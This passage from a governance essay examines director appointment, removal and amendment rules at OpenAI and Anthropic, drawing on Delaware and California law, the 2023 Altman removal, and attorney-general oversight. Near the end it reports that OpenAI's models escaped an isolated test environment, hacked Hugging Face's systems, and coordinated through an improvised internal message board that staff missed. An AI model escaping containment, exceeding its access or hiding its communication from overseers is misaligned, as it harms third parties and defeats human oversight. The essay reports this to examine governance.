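If only the three shareholder seats are staggered, a buyer with a majority of the votes would need three annual elections to fill them and would still have just three of seven directors. The trust's four seats would do much more to prevent a takeover than the staggered terms. Staggering would mostly disadvantage ordinary shareholders, who could vote on only one director a year after waiting for the founders' control to end. If all seven seats are staggered, the trust's appointments would follow the same timetable, but that would hardly matter as long as the trust could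 remove directors between elections.

Anthropic's trust can apparently remove three of its four directors at will today. According to Anthropic's filing, the Class T share "generally" gives the trust authority to elect and remove its directors. That authority must include removal without cause, because 凤凰网 reports that employees may get a vote when the trust removes the "designated" director without alleging misconduct. Such a vote would have no purpose if the trust always needed cause. The possible vote covers only the designated director's seat, not the other three.

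Whether the trust keeps its power to remove directors without cause after the Class F share ends depends on how the charter deals with section 141(k). Anthropic probably intends the trust to keep it. The trust's powers come from a different share with no expiration date, and the founders' departure gives the company no reason to weaken them, since the trust would then be the main protection for the mission. But this power is too important to leave in doubt, and one sentence in the charter would settle the question by preserving removal without cause for every director whom the Class T share elects.

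The staggered terms would matter most if the Class T share ended too. Shareholders would then elect all seven directors, and a buyer with a majority of the votes would need two elections to take control. That might only delay the change of control. The directors could use the extra year to find another buyer or persuade a regulator to intervene, but after it they would have no mission body to support them.

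Investors have a reason to dislike the plan. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi find that takeover defenses do worst at older companies, and Anthropic's board is due to become staggered only after most of its founders have left, perhaps decades from now. A mission body could still accept the plan, because the danger it cares about may grow when the founders leave. Even then, the trust could usefully review the staggered terms every few years, so that they don't outlast their usefulness.

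### Boards that choose their own members

Staggering the terms of a self-perpetuating board mainly spreads out the work of filling seats. A board of nine with three-year terms would consider three seats each year instead of nine every third year, which makes recruitment steadier and keeps some experienced directors in place. Staggering doesn't protect such a board from outside voters, because it has none, and the same directors would vote on a colleague's renewal under either system.

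Staggering also gives dissenters some protection. If all the terms on a nine-member board end together, a majority of five can refuse to renew the other four at a single meeting. With three terms ending each year, the five can drop at most three opponents at once, and an opponent with two years left can keep asking questions. OpenAI's first bylaws called for annual elections, so a majority could have declined to re-elect its critics in any year.

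Even with staggered terms, a united majority can replace all of its opponents within three years. Staggered terms also do not prevent resignations. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 left OpenAI's board under pressure from staff and investors, and longer or better-spaced terms would not have kept them there.

A board that staggers its terms should look at who is in each group as well as how many. If it has two directors who can judge a safety test, their terms should end in different years. Otherwise one bad round of appointments could leave the board with no one who can.

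## Deciding who can remove a director

An appointer who regrets a choice can wait for the director's term to end, but a power of removal lets someone act sooner. This power could belong to the appointer, the other directors, a nonprofit's members, a company's shareholders as a whole, or a court. Each has to meet a different legal standard, and founders can change only some of these standards.

### Removing a company director in Delaware

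Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors remove any or all of them, with or without cause. Because the majority is measured against all such shares, not just those voted, not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. There are two exceptions, for classified boards and for cumulative voting. Under cumulative voting, unless shareholders remove the whole board, they cannot remove a director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director.

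Only the class of shareholders that elected a director can vote to remove that director without cause. If there is cause, it seems that by default everyone who holds shares with votes on directors can vote on the removal. Ordinary shareholders could then remove a mission body's appointee, but they would have to show misconduct.

Delaware's best-known case on what counts as cause is *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), in which the company's president wanted shareholders to remove two hostile directors. The Court of Chancery held that a planned campaign of harassment would be cause, but that failing to cooperate with management or wanting to take control was not. It also held that the directors had a right to specific charges and a chance to answer them. A director who keeps demanding safety results from an AI developer could therefore have to argue that the demands are not harassment.

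Directors of a Delaware company cannot remove one another. According to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, the Court of Chancery repeated this rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010) when it struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a board.

Delaware law also limits how far founders can protect directors from removal. In 2015 investors wanted to replace directors of the oil company VAALCO Energy, whose charter and bylaws allowed removal only for cause. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down that restriction because VAALCO had neither a classified board nor cumulative voting, as Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) explains. In 2017 the same court rejected a bylaw of the diet company Nutrisystem that required a two-thirds vote to remove a director. According to Mondaq, the ruling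 covered only the bylaws. Section 102 of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, so a supermajority rule is safer in the charter.

A court can also remove a director under section 225(c), which Counsel Stack reproduces, but only if the director has already been convicted of a felony connected with the job or a court has found in an earlier case that the director breached the duty of loyalty. The company, or a shareholder acting for it, must then bring a second case and show that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. In 2012 Shocking Technologies sought a director's removal without first getting such a ruling or conviction. The court seriously doubted that it had the power to order this, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute*.

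Any director or shareholder can ask the court under section 225(a) to decide whether a removal was valid. The court checks whether the people who voted had the power to remove the director and followed the required procedure, but not whether a removal without cause was wise.

### Removing a nonprofit director

Delaware applies section 141(k) to nonprofits by replacing "stockholders" with "members". Since 2010 the state has required its nonstock corporations to have members, as Fox Rothschild's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Brings Clarity to Nonstock Corporations* notes. On a self-perpetuating board, the members are usually the directors. They can therefore vote as members to remove a fellow director by majority, which the directors of a stock corporation cannot do.

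A nonprofit also has more freedom to change the rule. Section 141(j) applies the rest of the section to nonstock corporations "[e]xcept as may be otherwise provided by the certificate of incorporation". A Delaware nonprofit could probably put a removal rule like VAALCO's in its certificate, even though that rule was invalid at a company.

Under California's *Corporations Code section 5222*, a majority of all members can remove a director of a charitable nonprofit without cause if the nonprofit has fewer than 50 members. If it has 50 or more, an ordinary members' vote is enough. If it has no members, a majority of the directors then in office can remove the director. A designator who chose a director can normally remove that director without anyone else's approval, and others can do so without cause only if the designator agrees in writing.

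California boards can also declare a seat vacant in a few cases, such as after a felony conviction or, if the bylaws already allowed it when the director was elected, after too many missed meetings. The state's courts have wider powers than Delaware's. Under section 5223 of the Corporations Code, a judge can remove a director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty without an earlier judgment, and can bar the person from re-election. A single fellow director or the attorney general can bring the case.

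The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation that holds charitable assets in California. The law of the state of incorporation normally governs internal matters such as removal, and the Foundation's agreement with the California Attorney General also measures its directors' duties by Delaware law. California's removal rules therefore probably do not apply to the Foundation, although the state supervises its charitable assets. This affects who can ask a court to remove a director, because Delaware's Section 225(c) mentions only the corporation and its stockholders as applicants. At the Foundation, the equivalents would be the board and its own members.

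### Who can remove whom at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table leaves out removal by a court, which is possible for all four kinds of director.

| Director | Who can remove without cause | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation director | A majority of the members, who under the 2016 bylaws are the directors | None known |
| OpenAI Group director | The Foundation's board | Two thirds of shareholders, for up to a third of the board in 12 months |
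| Anthropic Class T director | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a possible employee vote for one seat | By default, a majority of all voting shares, for cause |
| Anthropic's other directors | The founders' company, through the Class F share | None needed |

The Foundation may have amended its bylaws since 2016, and the terms of the 2025 restructuring deal only with removing OpenAI Group's directors.

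The shareholders' power to remove directors of OpenAI Group comes from the company's charter, which Not For Private Gain examined after the restructuring. This power explains why the agreement with California calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but not its power to remove them. When OpenAI describes its structure, it mentions only the Foundation's power to remove directors.

Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director. At the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and everyone else 47 percent. If every share has one vote and the Foundation objects, the other shareholders hold 74 percent of the votes and need just under 67 percent, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. But the Foundation's stake will shrink if the company issues more stock, which would make a removal easier.

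With nine directors on OpenAI Group's board, shareholders could remove three in a year. The Foundation would choose the replacements and, unless the charter forbids it, could reappoint the same people. The campaign still worries that shareholders could single out directors who put the mission first. A director who expects a public fight with Microsoft and other large investors may become more careful, even if the Foundation would win it.

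At Anthropic, it is unclear who can remove the trust's directors for cause. If the charter does not address this, section 141(k) could let the founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, supply most of the votes needed to remove one of those directors for misconduct. The founders would have to defend the charge in court, so they could not easily use this power to silence a critic. A charter could prevent this by letting only the trust remove its directors, with or without cause.

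Dismissing a chief executive does not necessarily remove them from the board. Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but only the holders of the general vote can remove him as a director, and the founders' company has a majority of that vote. He could therefore lose the job and still vote on his successor's performance. OpenAI's rules allow a similar outcome for Sam Altman, who would keep his seat on each board until the Foundation's directors voted him off.

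### The removals of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board. The four also dismissed Altman as chief executive. Brockman, who had chaired the board, could have stayed on as an employee but resigned that day.

If the 2016 bylaws in OpenAI's registration form still applied, a majority of all six members, or four, could remove a director without needing a reason. As with electing a director, the four could do it by written consent, without telling the other two.

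Dismissing the chief executive was harder because it required a board decision, made either at a meeting, normally with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or by the written agreement of the whole board. But under the bylaws, once the four had removed Altman and Brockman as directors, they were the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by written agreement. Whether or not they acted in that order, the power to remove colleagues made the notice rule easy to avoid.

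The number of votes needed also falls as directors are removed. Removing Altman took four of six votes, but he lost his membership along with his seat, so three of the remaining five could then have removed Brockman. After that, any three of the last four could have removed the fourth. When Ilya Sutskever publicly expressed regret for the decision three days later, the other three could lawfully have removed him too.

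A majority of a self-perpetuating board with these rules can remove any minority. Five directors out of eleven could all lose their seats, though half of an even-numbered board could not, because a tie removes nobody. On the Foundation's present board, six directors could remove both Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the only two who do not also sit on the company's board. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano was due to join the committee that can halt a model's release. If removed from the board, he would lose that role as well.

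According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the restructuring terms require at least two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board. This gives Kolter and Christiano some indirect protection, because the majority would have to replace them with other outsiders. But the rule doesn't stop the majority from removing either of them.

### At will or for cause

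A mission body that can remove directors at will can replace those who are passive or too close to management, even though neither is misconduct. Proving cause also takes time, and the director keeps voting and reading confidential papers in the meantime.

If the appointer can remove directors at will, they may avoid telling it things it does not want to hear. Allowing removal only for cause protects directors who speak up. It equally protects those who never say anything, who are probably the larger group.

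The better rule depends on who can remove directors. A trust or foundation that is independent of management should be able to remove the company's directors at will, because they are there to carry out its purpose and it has little to gain from silencing them. Dissenters on a self-perpetuating board need more protection, because their colleagues may want to remove them for their criticism and no appointer above the board can reverse the decision.

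OpenAI allows directors to be removed without cause at both the Foundation and the company. At the company, this rule would be right if the two boards were separate, but nine people sit on both. They are unlikely to use the power against themselves and could easily use it against a lone critic.

### Supermajorities, reasons, delay and consent

The simplest compromise is to require a supermajority to remove a director. At Anthropic, this rule would have to apply to the trustees' decision on how to vote the trust's Class T stock, for example by requiring four of five trustees to agree. Requiring two thirds of the stock itself would change nothing, since the trust owns the only share.

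The size of the required majority and whether vacant seats count toward it also matter. A two-thirds rule would not have saved Altman's seat in 2023, because the four directors who removed him made up exactly two thirds of the six-member board. A three-quarters rule would have blocked his removal by requiring five votes. If a two-thirds rule had counted all nine seats that OpenAI had recently filled, removal would have required six votes, including Altman's own. Counting vacant seats stops a faction from exploiting vacancies, but it can also make removal impossible on a depleted board.

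Lawyers often advise boards against giving reasons for a removal. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law* warns that a removed director may sue over whether the stated cause was true or was the real reason. It recommends leaving reasons out of the minutes when a board removes someone without cause. This is sensible for a small charity with a difficult trustee, but the public has a strong interest in knowing whether a director of an AI developer was removed over poor attendance or over a dangerous model. The board could give its reasons in confidence to an outside panel, which would publish only whether the removal followed a disagreement about safety.

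Under British company law, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority, but they must give the company 28 days' notice and vote at a meeting rather than by written consent. The director can speak at the meeting and can normally have a written reply sent to shareholders beforehand. A mission body could adopt much the same procedure and still make the final decision.

A delay before removal suits an outside director better than a chief executive who sits on the board. Altman's supporters had no warning of his dismissal, yet they reversed it in four days. With 28 days' notice, he could have organized staff and investors before the vote. A board could apply the delay to removing him as a director but not to dismissing him as chief executive. It could also withhold sensitive papers from a director accused of leaking secrets while an outsider investigates.

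The last compromise is to require a second body's consent, as California's rule on designators does. If an independent panel had nominated a Foundation director, a rule could require the other directors to get the panel's written agreement before removing that person. They would then have to persuade people who are not part of the board's disputes. The panel might defend its own nominee too readily, so it should have a deadline for answering, and the removal should go ahead if the panel misses it.

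For a self-perpetuating board, requiring a second body's consent to remove a director seems more useful than requiring a supermajority, stated reasons or a delay. A supermajority rule protects an obstructive ally of management as well as a critic of management, and a determined majority can still remove a director after giving reasons or waiting. An outside body can distinguish between the ally and the critic, provided that the board does not choose that body's members.

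### Removal without a vote

Most boards that want to remove a director ask for a resignation instead of holding a vote. The Nonprofit Law Blog suggests a tactful conversation, perhaps with an honorary title or public thanks. This spares everyone embarrassment but hides the reason for the departure. For example, the private reason for Reid Hoffman's exit from OpenAI's board was reportedly less friendly than the respectable public explanation.

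An appointer could ask each new director for a signed resignation letter to use later. Section 141(b) lets a resignation depend on a future event. It expressly allows a resignation to be irrevocable only if it depends on the director failing to win a required vote for re-election, so a director could probably withdraw any other kind before it takes effect. A charter should still forbid such letters, because a director who has signed one may feel bound by it.

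Federal securities rules have applied to Anthropic since its stock market listing in November 2026, so it must report a director's resignation within four business days. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, Anthropic must also describe the dispute and file any letter the director wrote about it. OpenAI is still private and has no such duty, but the Foundation could voluntarily adopt the same rule for both boards.

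Non-renewal attracts even less attention, and it makes protection against removal almost worthless on a board with yearly elections. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued her fellow directors over a payment to the founder's son. Her term ended during the case, and the board did not re-elect her. A lower court ruled that she had therefore lost the right to sue, but California's Supreme Court disagreed in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023). A California board can still decline to re-elect a director who is suing, but this no longer ends the director's lawsuit.

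Boards can also outnumber a critic by adding seats. Suppose a board of eleven requires a two-thirds vote for removal, which is eight votes, but only a simple majority to enlarge itself. Six allies can add four friends, which gives them ten of fifteen votes, the two thirds they need to remove all five opponents. Any supermajority for removal should therefore apply to enlargement too. Shrinking the board is less dangerous, because *Kurtz*, California's statute and OpenAI's 2016 bylaws all stop a smaller board size from ending a sitting director's term early.

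A majority may be able to sideline a critic without removing them from the board. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors in office decide how committee members are appointed and removed. If the same rule still applies, the Foundation's majority could take Christiano off the safety committee but leave him on the board, where he would usually be outvoted and would have no part in deciding whether to halt a model. A rule that protects a safety expert's board seat should also protect their committee seat.

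## Deciding who can change or end the appointment rules

The rules on seats, terms and removal exist only in charters, bylaws and trust agreements, all of which somebody has the power to amend. If a bare majority of shareholders can amend the document that lets a foundation appoint four of seven directors, the foundation keeps that right only until such a majority votes to remove it.

### Amendment, merger and conversion

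Shareholders of a Delaware company cannot amend its charter by themselves, because Section 242 of the Delaware Code requires the board to approve a change before a majority of the voting stock can adopt it. A mission body can therefore stop most amendments before they reach shareholders if its directors form a majority of the board and vote together, but not if it has only two directors out of seven.

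The same section gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would harm its powers or special rights. A foundation that holds the only share of its class can use this vote as a veto. But courts read the protection narrowly. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court denied a separate vote to holders of non-voting stock in Fox and Snap, which had amended their charters to shield officers from some lawsuits. The court held that the right to sue was not a special feature of those shares. A foundation might lose a similar argument about an amendment that doubled the size of the board, because its share would still elect the same number of directors.

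Founders can further protect the foundation's seats, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote of all stock to change them. Shareholders can't lower that threshold first with a smaller vote, because Section 242 requires the same two-thirds vote to lower or remove it.

A merger also needs the approval of the board and a majority of the voting stock, but a special class gets no separate vote unless the charter grants one. A similar risk arises when a company converts into another kind of entity or moves to another state's law, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas in 2024. Delaware used to require every shareholder's consent for such conversions, but since 2022 a majority has been enough. A carefully drafted charter requires the mission body's consent to both mergers and conversions.

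### How shareholders could override Anthropic's trust

From the start, Anthropic gave its stockholders a way to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust's powers under the 2023 terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe". The same procedures applied to changes to the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company.

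Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be. This omission was part of the reason Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. If investors could easily dissolve the trust, the trustees might avoid annoying them, so the investors would never have to use that power.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the numbers later that year. Shareholders could approve a change in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

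| Approval needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1: all voting stock together, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |
| Route 2: founders' voting common stock, and | a majority | 75% |
| preferred stock from the Series A, an early funding round, and | a majority | 50% |
| all other voting preferred stock | a majority | 75% |

A charter amendment also needed the votes of three quarters of the directors, so shareholders could not pass one alone. After learning more about who held the stock, the post's author tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable".

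Morley and colleagues explain that the supermajority was meant to grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful. But the increase came a year after the trust gained the right to fill a majority of seats, whether or not it had filled them. Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until April 2026, so the period when the rules were easier to correct had ended before anyone could see how that majority behaved. The year should have started when trust-appointed directors first held a majority.

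By October 2026 the charter contained no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. An override there could be just as powerful, because the trust agreement determines who votes the share. If shareholders could rewrite that agreement, they could install new trustees, who would elect new directors, who could then approve any charter amendment the shareholders wanted.

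The November listing left Anthropic with five classes of common stock and no preferred stockholders, so Route 2, which depends on preferred stockholders' votes, cannot work as written. It is uncertain whether the 85 percent rule survived. In its registration statement, Anthropic says only that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors.

Employees may also have a say in overriding the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes their Class E stock as voting on "specified protections". Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which at least partly fits the vote on the designated director. If his conclusion also applies to changes in the trust's powers, outside investors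 may have lost the failsafe they had in 2023.

### Who could reach 85 percent

If the 85 percent rule survived and still counts all stock with a general vote except Class T, the founders' Class F share supplies 50.1 percent of the counted votes and the Class A shares together supply 49.9 percent.

The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each or 1.7 billion together, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so there are about 17 billion shares in all. Amazon, Google and the fund hold roughly a third of these as non-voting Class N shares (unrelated to OpenAI's Class N), which leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders therefore own around 15 percent of Class A, which adds about 7 percentage points to their share of the general vote.

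| Who votes for the change | Share of the general vote | Reaches 75%? | Reaches 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | 0% | No | No |
| Every Class A share, without Class F | 49.9% | No | No |
| Class F and the founders' Class A shares | About 57% | No | No |
| The same, plus half of all other Class A shares | About 79% | Yes | No |
| The same, plus two thirds of all other Class A shares | About 86% | Yes | Yes |

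Investors could not reach either threshold while the founders opposed them. The founders would need about two thirds of everyone else's votes to reach 85 percent. That would be hard because the rule counts all outstanding shares, including those of the many small shareholders who never vote. If the founders were deadlocked, however, the Class F votes would generally follow the Class A split, and 85 percent of Class A would be enough.

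Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. Zinner reports that all of these shares were Class N, so they would not count either.

In June, before the founders had their special share, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. On the assumptions above, investors now need the founders' help to do this.

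### When the Class F or Class T share ends

The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days. If a majority of the remaining founders still decides how to vote the share, two people could control 50.1 percent of the general vote just before the share disappears.

The Class T share could end if the trust agreed to convert it or if an override removed it. The table shows who would elect the seven directors in each case, assuming the general vote fills any seats the trust loses.

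| | Class F still exists | Class F has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Class T still exists | Trust elects four, founders elect three | Trust elects four, Class A holders elect three |
| Class T has ended | Founders elect all seven | Class A holders elect all seven |

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. It would certainly have more influence on the board than any other single party, and the board would also become staggered. But Class A holders would gain the whole general vote, including any power to override the trust. If the founders kept all their present shares, they would have about 15 percent of that vote, roughly what they would need to block an 85 percent majority. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them with about 3 percent. The trust's protection would then depend on investors disagreeing with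 one another.

While Class F exists, the danger comes from the founders, who would gain four seats if the trust lost its share. They may never want those seats, but people who would gain from ending a check on themselves should not have the main say in whether it ends.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone else. KSL reports that even if the new holder were not bound by the mission, directors would have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This protection is weak because the new holder would choose most of the directors, and Delaware courts give directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion over how to balance that purpose against profit. A charter could instead cancel the share's votes on transfer unless the new holder had accepted the same purpose and an independent body had approved the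 transfer.

### Giving up OpenAI Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds OpenAI Class N stock, and its board alone decides whether to give up that stock, without a vote by investors or employees. Under Delaware's default rule, six of the Foundation's eleven directors can hold a valid meeting, and four of those six can pass a motion. Four directors could therefore give up control of OpenAI unless the Foundation's bylaws require more, although California's attorney general is entitled to 21 days' notice of certain changes.

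The Foundation could also give up control gradually. It can veto the most important charter changes, including a new mission and most new stock that carries a vote on directors, but it can also approve them. For example, it could keep its own stock and approve a new class that lets investors elect three directors, then later let them elect three more. Other charter amendments need only the approval of OpenAI Group's board and shareholders, but the Foundation can usually stop those too because it appoints the board.

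OpenAI's board proposed giving up control in December 2024, so another attempt is quite possible. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list OpenAI at a reasonable valuation. The Foundation's directors could present this as good for charity, because the Foundation's stake in the company might be worth more if new investors got votes. Anthropic's trust has no such incentive, because its share has no economic value.

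The Foundation could make it harder to give up its control of OpenAI Group by requiring the votes of three quarters of all its directors, including both of those who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The other nine, who help run the company, would then have to persuade those two before giving up control.

### Permanence and correction

A rule that nobody can change protects a mission from investors, but it also preserves the founders' mistakes. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune to create a school for poor white orphan boys. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that the city board in charge of the school could not turn away Black applicants. A Pennsylvania court then replaced that board with private trustees, so the restriction stayed in place, and the school did not admit its first Black students until 1968.

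Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever stock. Unilever could not easily remove the directors, but in 2022 it gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, against the directors' wishes. It later spun off its ice cream business.

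Ben & Jerry's directors had strong protection against removal, but they still lost to Unilever because it could sell what they were protecting. The new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, then changed the appointment rules, announcing in December 2025 a nine-year limit on directors' service that made the board's chair ineligible to continue.

Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because investors can end the trust. He told Gioino that the trustees "don't want to be thrown out" and would back off if investors strongly objected. Stein-Perlman expected the same effect but feared it. Fried is right that a mission body needs some limit, since trustees can be reckless or wrong. But investors will object most strongly to expensive safety decisions, which are the decisions Anthropic created the trust for. An override should therefore be available if the trustees stop doing their job, but it should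 require much more than a dispute about lost profit.

### Sunsets, reviews and outside consent

A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date or after a set event. Investors often want one for founders' special shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other shareholders, recommends a limit of seven years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented evidence for such limits. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent special shares traded at a discount to those whose special shares had a sunset. But companies that accept a sunset may differ in other ways, and share prices are weak evidence about safety.

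The Class F share ends when a particular event occurs, which is appropriate because the case for the share depends on the founders' judgment. A fixed end date would be a poor fit for the Class T share, because managers and investors could delay a dangerous project until the trust lost its power, and nobody can tell now whether AI will need more or less oversight by then.

Periodic review avoids that deadline. New York State asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise its constitution. In 2017 more than four in five of those who voted on the question said no, and the constitution stayed in force. AI developers change too quickly for a 20-year gap, so a mission body could have an outside panel review its appointment rules every five years and publish the results. The rules would continue unless the people entitled to change them did so.

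A review does not settle who must agree to a change. For small changes, such as adding a trustee or lengthening a term, agreement from the trustees and one independent body should be enough. Ending the mission body's majority should also require a large shareholder vote and a second vote at least six months later. The independent body should gain neither seats nor money from the change. It might be captured or cease to exist, so the charter should name a substitute and set a deadline for the body's answer. If the body misses the deadline, the decision should pass to the substitute, because automatic approval would reward anyone who could keep the body from meeting.

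## Supervision by attorneys general, courts and the public

Directors can follow every appointment rule and still neglect the mission. Outsiders cannot vote to replace the OpenAI Foundation's directors, and the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors answer mainly to one another. An outsider who thinks either group has failed must persuade a state official to act, find someone with the right to sue, or make the failure public.

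### What an attorney general can do

A charity's property is meant to benefit the public, so American states let their attorneys general investigate and sue charities on the public's behalf. Delaware and California both have a clear claim to supervise the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a Delaware corporation and the California Attorney General supervises out-of-state nonprofits that hold charitable assets in California.

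These powers don't directly cover OpenAI Group, which is not a charity. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the attorneys general could still intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission. In principle they could, but the state would have to prove a breach of duty, and courts rarely treat a poor choice of director as one.

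Pennsylvania's experience with Hershey shows both the strength and a danger of this supervision. The state had no seat or vote on the board of the trust that controls the chocolate company on behalf of a children's school, yet it twice helped change the board's membership. In 2002 the board decided to sell the company, and the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, won a court order that stopped the sale. Most of the board left within months. In 2016 the attorney general's office negotiated the departure of several long-serving directors and a ten-year limit on service.

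But Fisher was running for governor in 2002, and the sale threatened local jobs. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from the share price that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. If that estimate is right, the attorney general protected the town at the expense of the children the trust was meant to help.

### The October 2025 agreements

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's restructuring plans. California and Delaware then each agreed not to object, in return for 20 largely identical commitments. The best known is that the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.

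The chair of the Foundation's safety committee may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but may attend all its board and committee meetings. The company must send the chair whatever it regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, which is stricter than the usual duty to balance a public benefit against profit.

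Other terms keep the state informed. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior company staff must be available four times a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its stock. The 21 days start only when the notice includes all the material facts. The Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review such a change, but not for experts who check everyday compliance.

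Neither state received a seat on either board, a veto over nominees or a vote on removing directors. If the Foundation decided to give up its appointment right, the notice period would give California three weeks to persuade the Foundation to stop or to seek a court order, but California could not veto the decision itself.

The notice rule protects the Foundation's power over the company, but it doesn't cover how the Foundation chooses its own directors. The Foundation's board could change its bylaws or remove a critic without giving 21 days' notice. Requiring notice of both would be a modest addition, and it would warn the state while the critic could still explain the dispute.

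California had its own interests in the deal. The agreement's opening clauses mention thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and its first term keeps both headquarters in the state. This helps California keep supervising the Foundation. It also gives the state a reason not to drive OpenAI away, much as Hershey's jobs gave Pennsylvania a reason to block a sale.

### Compliance after a year

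In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed all 20 commitments. It judged five met and eight only "presumed" met, mostly because outsiders could not check them. It judged three potentially breached and reached a mixed verdict or no firm verdict on the other four. The table covers the terms that most directly concern directors.

| Commitment | Verdict in September 2026 | Publicly known facts |
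|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove company directors | Compliant | It still holds the OpenAI Class N stock |
| Safety chair sits only on the Foundation's board | Presumed compliant | Zico Kolter still has the role |
| Second Foundation-only director within a year | To be determined | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Sam Altman is a manager, but many others have related business interests |
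| Yearly training for directors on both boards | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation |
| Regular meetings with the state | Presumed compliant | Dates and contents are private |
| Annual public report on the mission | To be determined | The first was due around the end of October |
| 21 days' notice | Presumed compliant | No known event had triggered it |

Christiano's appointment, which the OpenAI Foundation linked to its commitments to the two states, was the closest OpenAI came to an answer. It did not address the campaign's other complaints. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from the agreement's first anniversary, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. The appointment may not have met the requirement at all, because the California text promises that a "current" Foundation director will serve only on the Foundation's board, and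 Christiano was not a director when the parties signed it.

The campaign was most worried about the safety committee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an improvised internal message board since May, and staff had noticed some of this but had not recognized its significance. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

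Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the campaign thinks. But "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of the Foundation, whose committee can stop a model's release.

California responded to the Hugging Face attack with a subpoena at the end of September and a lawsuit on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta alleges OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered it, which would make the company a "public nuisance". The state wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory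 has identified.

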